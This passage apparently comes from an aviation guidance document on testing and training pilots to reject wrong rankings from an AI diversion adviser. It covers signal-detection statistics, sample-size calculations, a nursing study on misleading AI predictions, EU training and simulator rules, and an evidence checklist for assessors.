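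The formula for d′ assumes that pilots' impressions of right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change just because pilots have become more cautious. The formula also gives no finite result when either rejection rate is 0% or 100%, which happens often in short tests. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of decisions, so four rejections out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The applicant should always report both rejection rates alongside d′.

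### How many pilots to test

Suppose the applicant expects training to cut commission errors from 50% to 25%, with one wrong ranking per pilot. The usual formula for the number of pilots in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.50, p₂ is 0.25, and p is their average, 0.375. The factor 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The factor 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference. The result is 57.7, so the applicant needs about 58 trained and 58 untrained pilots.

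With 20 pilots in each group, the test would detect this difference only about one time in three. To detect a smaller effect, such as a fall from 50% to 40%, the applicant would need about 388 pilots per group.

If two pilots choose an airport together, their choice counts as one result. The applicant would then need 58 crews per group, or 232 pilots in total. Giving each crew several wrong rankings would reduce this number, but not proportionally, because crews who miss one error are more likely to miss another. Each error would also make the crew more alert to the next one.

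A perfect result can be misleading when the group is small. If none of 20 pilots makes an error, the true error rate could still be about 14%. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/20). At that rate, a group of 20 would make no errors about one time in 20. To bring the limit down to 5%, the applicant would need to test 59 pilots and see no errors.

### Testing crews with good, mediocre and poor advice

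A much larger experiment at Ohio State University supports varying the quality of the advice. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Depending on the case, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, AI notes marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

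*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants in the study did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, but 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The measure was how well their ratings of concern separated emergencies from other cases. A result 100% worse means that participants were equally concerned about emergencies and other patients, and a result more than 100% worse means that they were less concerned about the emergencies.

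Adding the notes to the prediction made little difference, even when the data they marked did not support the prediction. Participants also did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, although they easily handled some of the same cases without its help.

The researchers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods conclude that evaluators should test people and algorithms together at good, mediocre and poor levels of algorithm performance, and report the results for each level separately. They have an interest in this conclusion because they developed the testing method they recommend and are building software for it. The participants in their study were not pilots, most were students, and they judged recorded cases. The effects may therefore differ in size on a flight deck, but the reasons for reporting each level separately still apply.

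For the diversion adviser, good advice could be the best airport, shown with 90% confidence. Mediocre advice could be a usable airport with narrower margins than the one ranked below it. Poor advice could be an unusable airport, also shown with 90% confidence. A control group should face the same situations with the table of airports but no ranking.

Suppose crews choose a usable airport 95% of the time with good advice and 30% of the time with poor advice. Control crews, who fly the same scenarios without advice, choose one 90% of the time in the first set and 75% in the second. Good advice therefore adds 5 percentage points and poor advice subtracts 45. Leaving mediocre advice aside, the ranking helps overall only if more than nine in ten recommendations are good. Training could lower this threshold by reducing the loss from poor advice.

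### Fitting the programme into existing rules

In Europe, an aircraft manufacturer supplies operational suitability data, which include minimum pilot training requirements for the aircraft type. Training organisations must cover the mandatory parts. If the adviser is built into the aircraft, the applicant can propose adding wrong-advice exercises to these data, so that every airline using the adviser has to include them. An adviser on a portable tablet would normally fall outside the type-specific data, and each airline would have to arrange the training through its own procedures.

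Evidence-based training, an approach to recurrent training that European airlines can adopt, suits this subject well. Airlines choose scenarios using data from operations and training, so they could base some on their own reports of wrong AI advice. Instructors assess competencies such as decision-making and workload management. But a crew might get a good grade for calm discussion and still choose an unusable airport, so instructors should also record whether the crew found the error in the advice.

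Other airlines rely on regular proficiency checks, typically every six months. These can test whether pilots know the procedures for low confidence and domain alerts. A single planted error would be a poor pass-or-fail test, because if trained crews reject 70% of wrong advice, about three in ten would fail even if all were equally skilled. The airline should therefore plant errors in training rather than in checks, and use the combined results to judge the programme.

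New EU simulator rules may make the programme cheaper. MD80.it's *L'EASA modernizza le flight simulation training devices rules per supportare l'innovazione* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/781 replaces fixed simulator categories with a description of what each device can do. It also lets airlines and training organisations choose the best device for each training objective. Crews could practise recognising bad rankings on a simple touchscreen trainer and save the full simulator for high-workload scenarios. Every device should run the same version of the adviser as the aircraft.

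Specific training rules for AI advisers are still to come, but developers are already demonstrating such systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by that September. Kairós Aeroespacial designed FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition, to help crews compare options and identify uncertainty.

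### Evidence an assessor should ask for

- The source of each training error in test or service records, and the evidence that a crew could have used to detect it
- The adviser's software version in the simulator, and the method the instructor used to produce each error
- The proportion of wrong advice at every stage, and what instructors told pilots about it
- Instructions that tell instructors how to save time without overruling correct decisions
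- Rejection rates for right and wrong advice before and after training, with d′
- Separate results for good, mediocre and poor advice, compared with crews who had no ranking
- The sample-size calculation, made before the test, and the range of true error rates consistent with the results
- Results from a retest at least six months later, with unfamiliar kinds of error and an untrained comparison group
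- The time crews took to decide, including the slowest crews
- A plan for changing the exercises and repeating the tests when a new software version brings different errors
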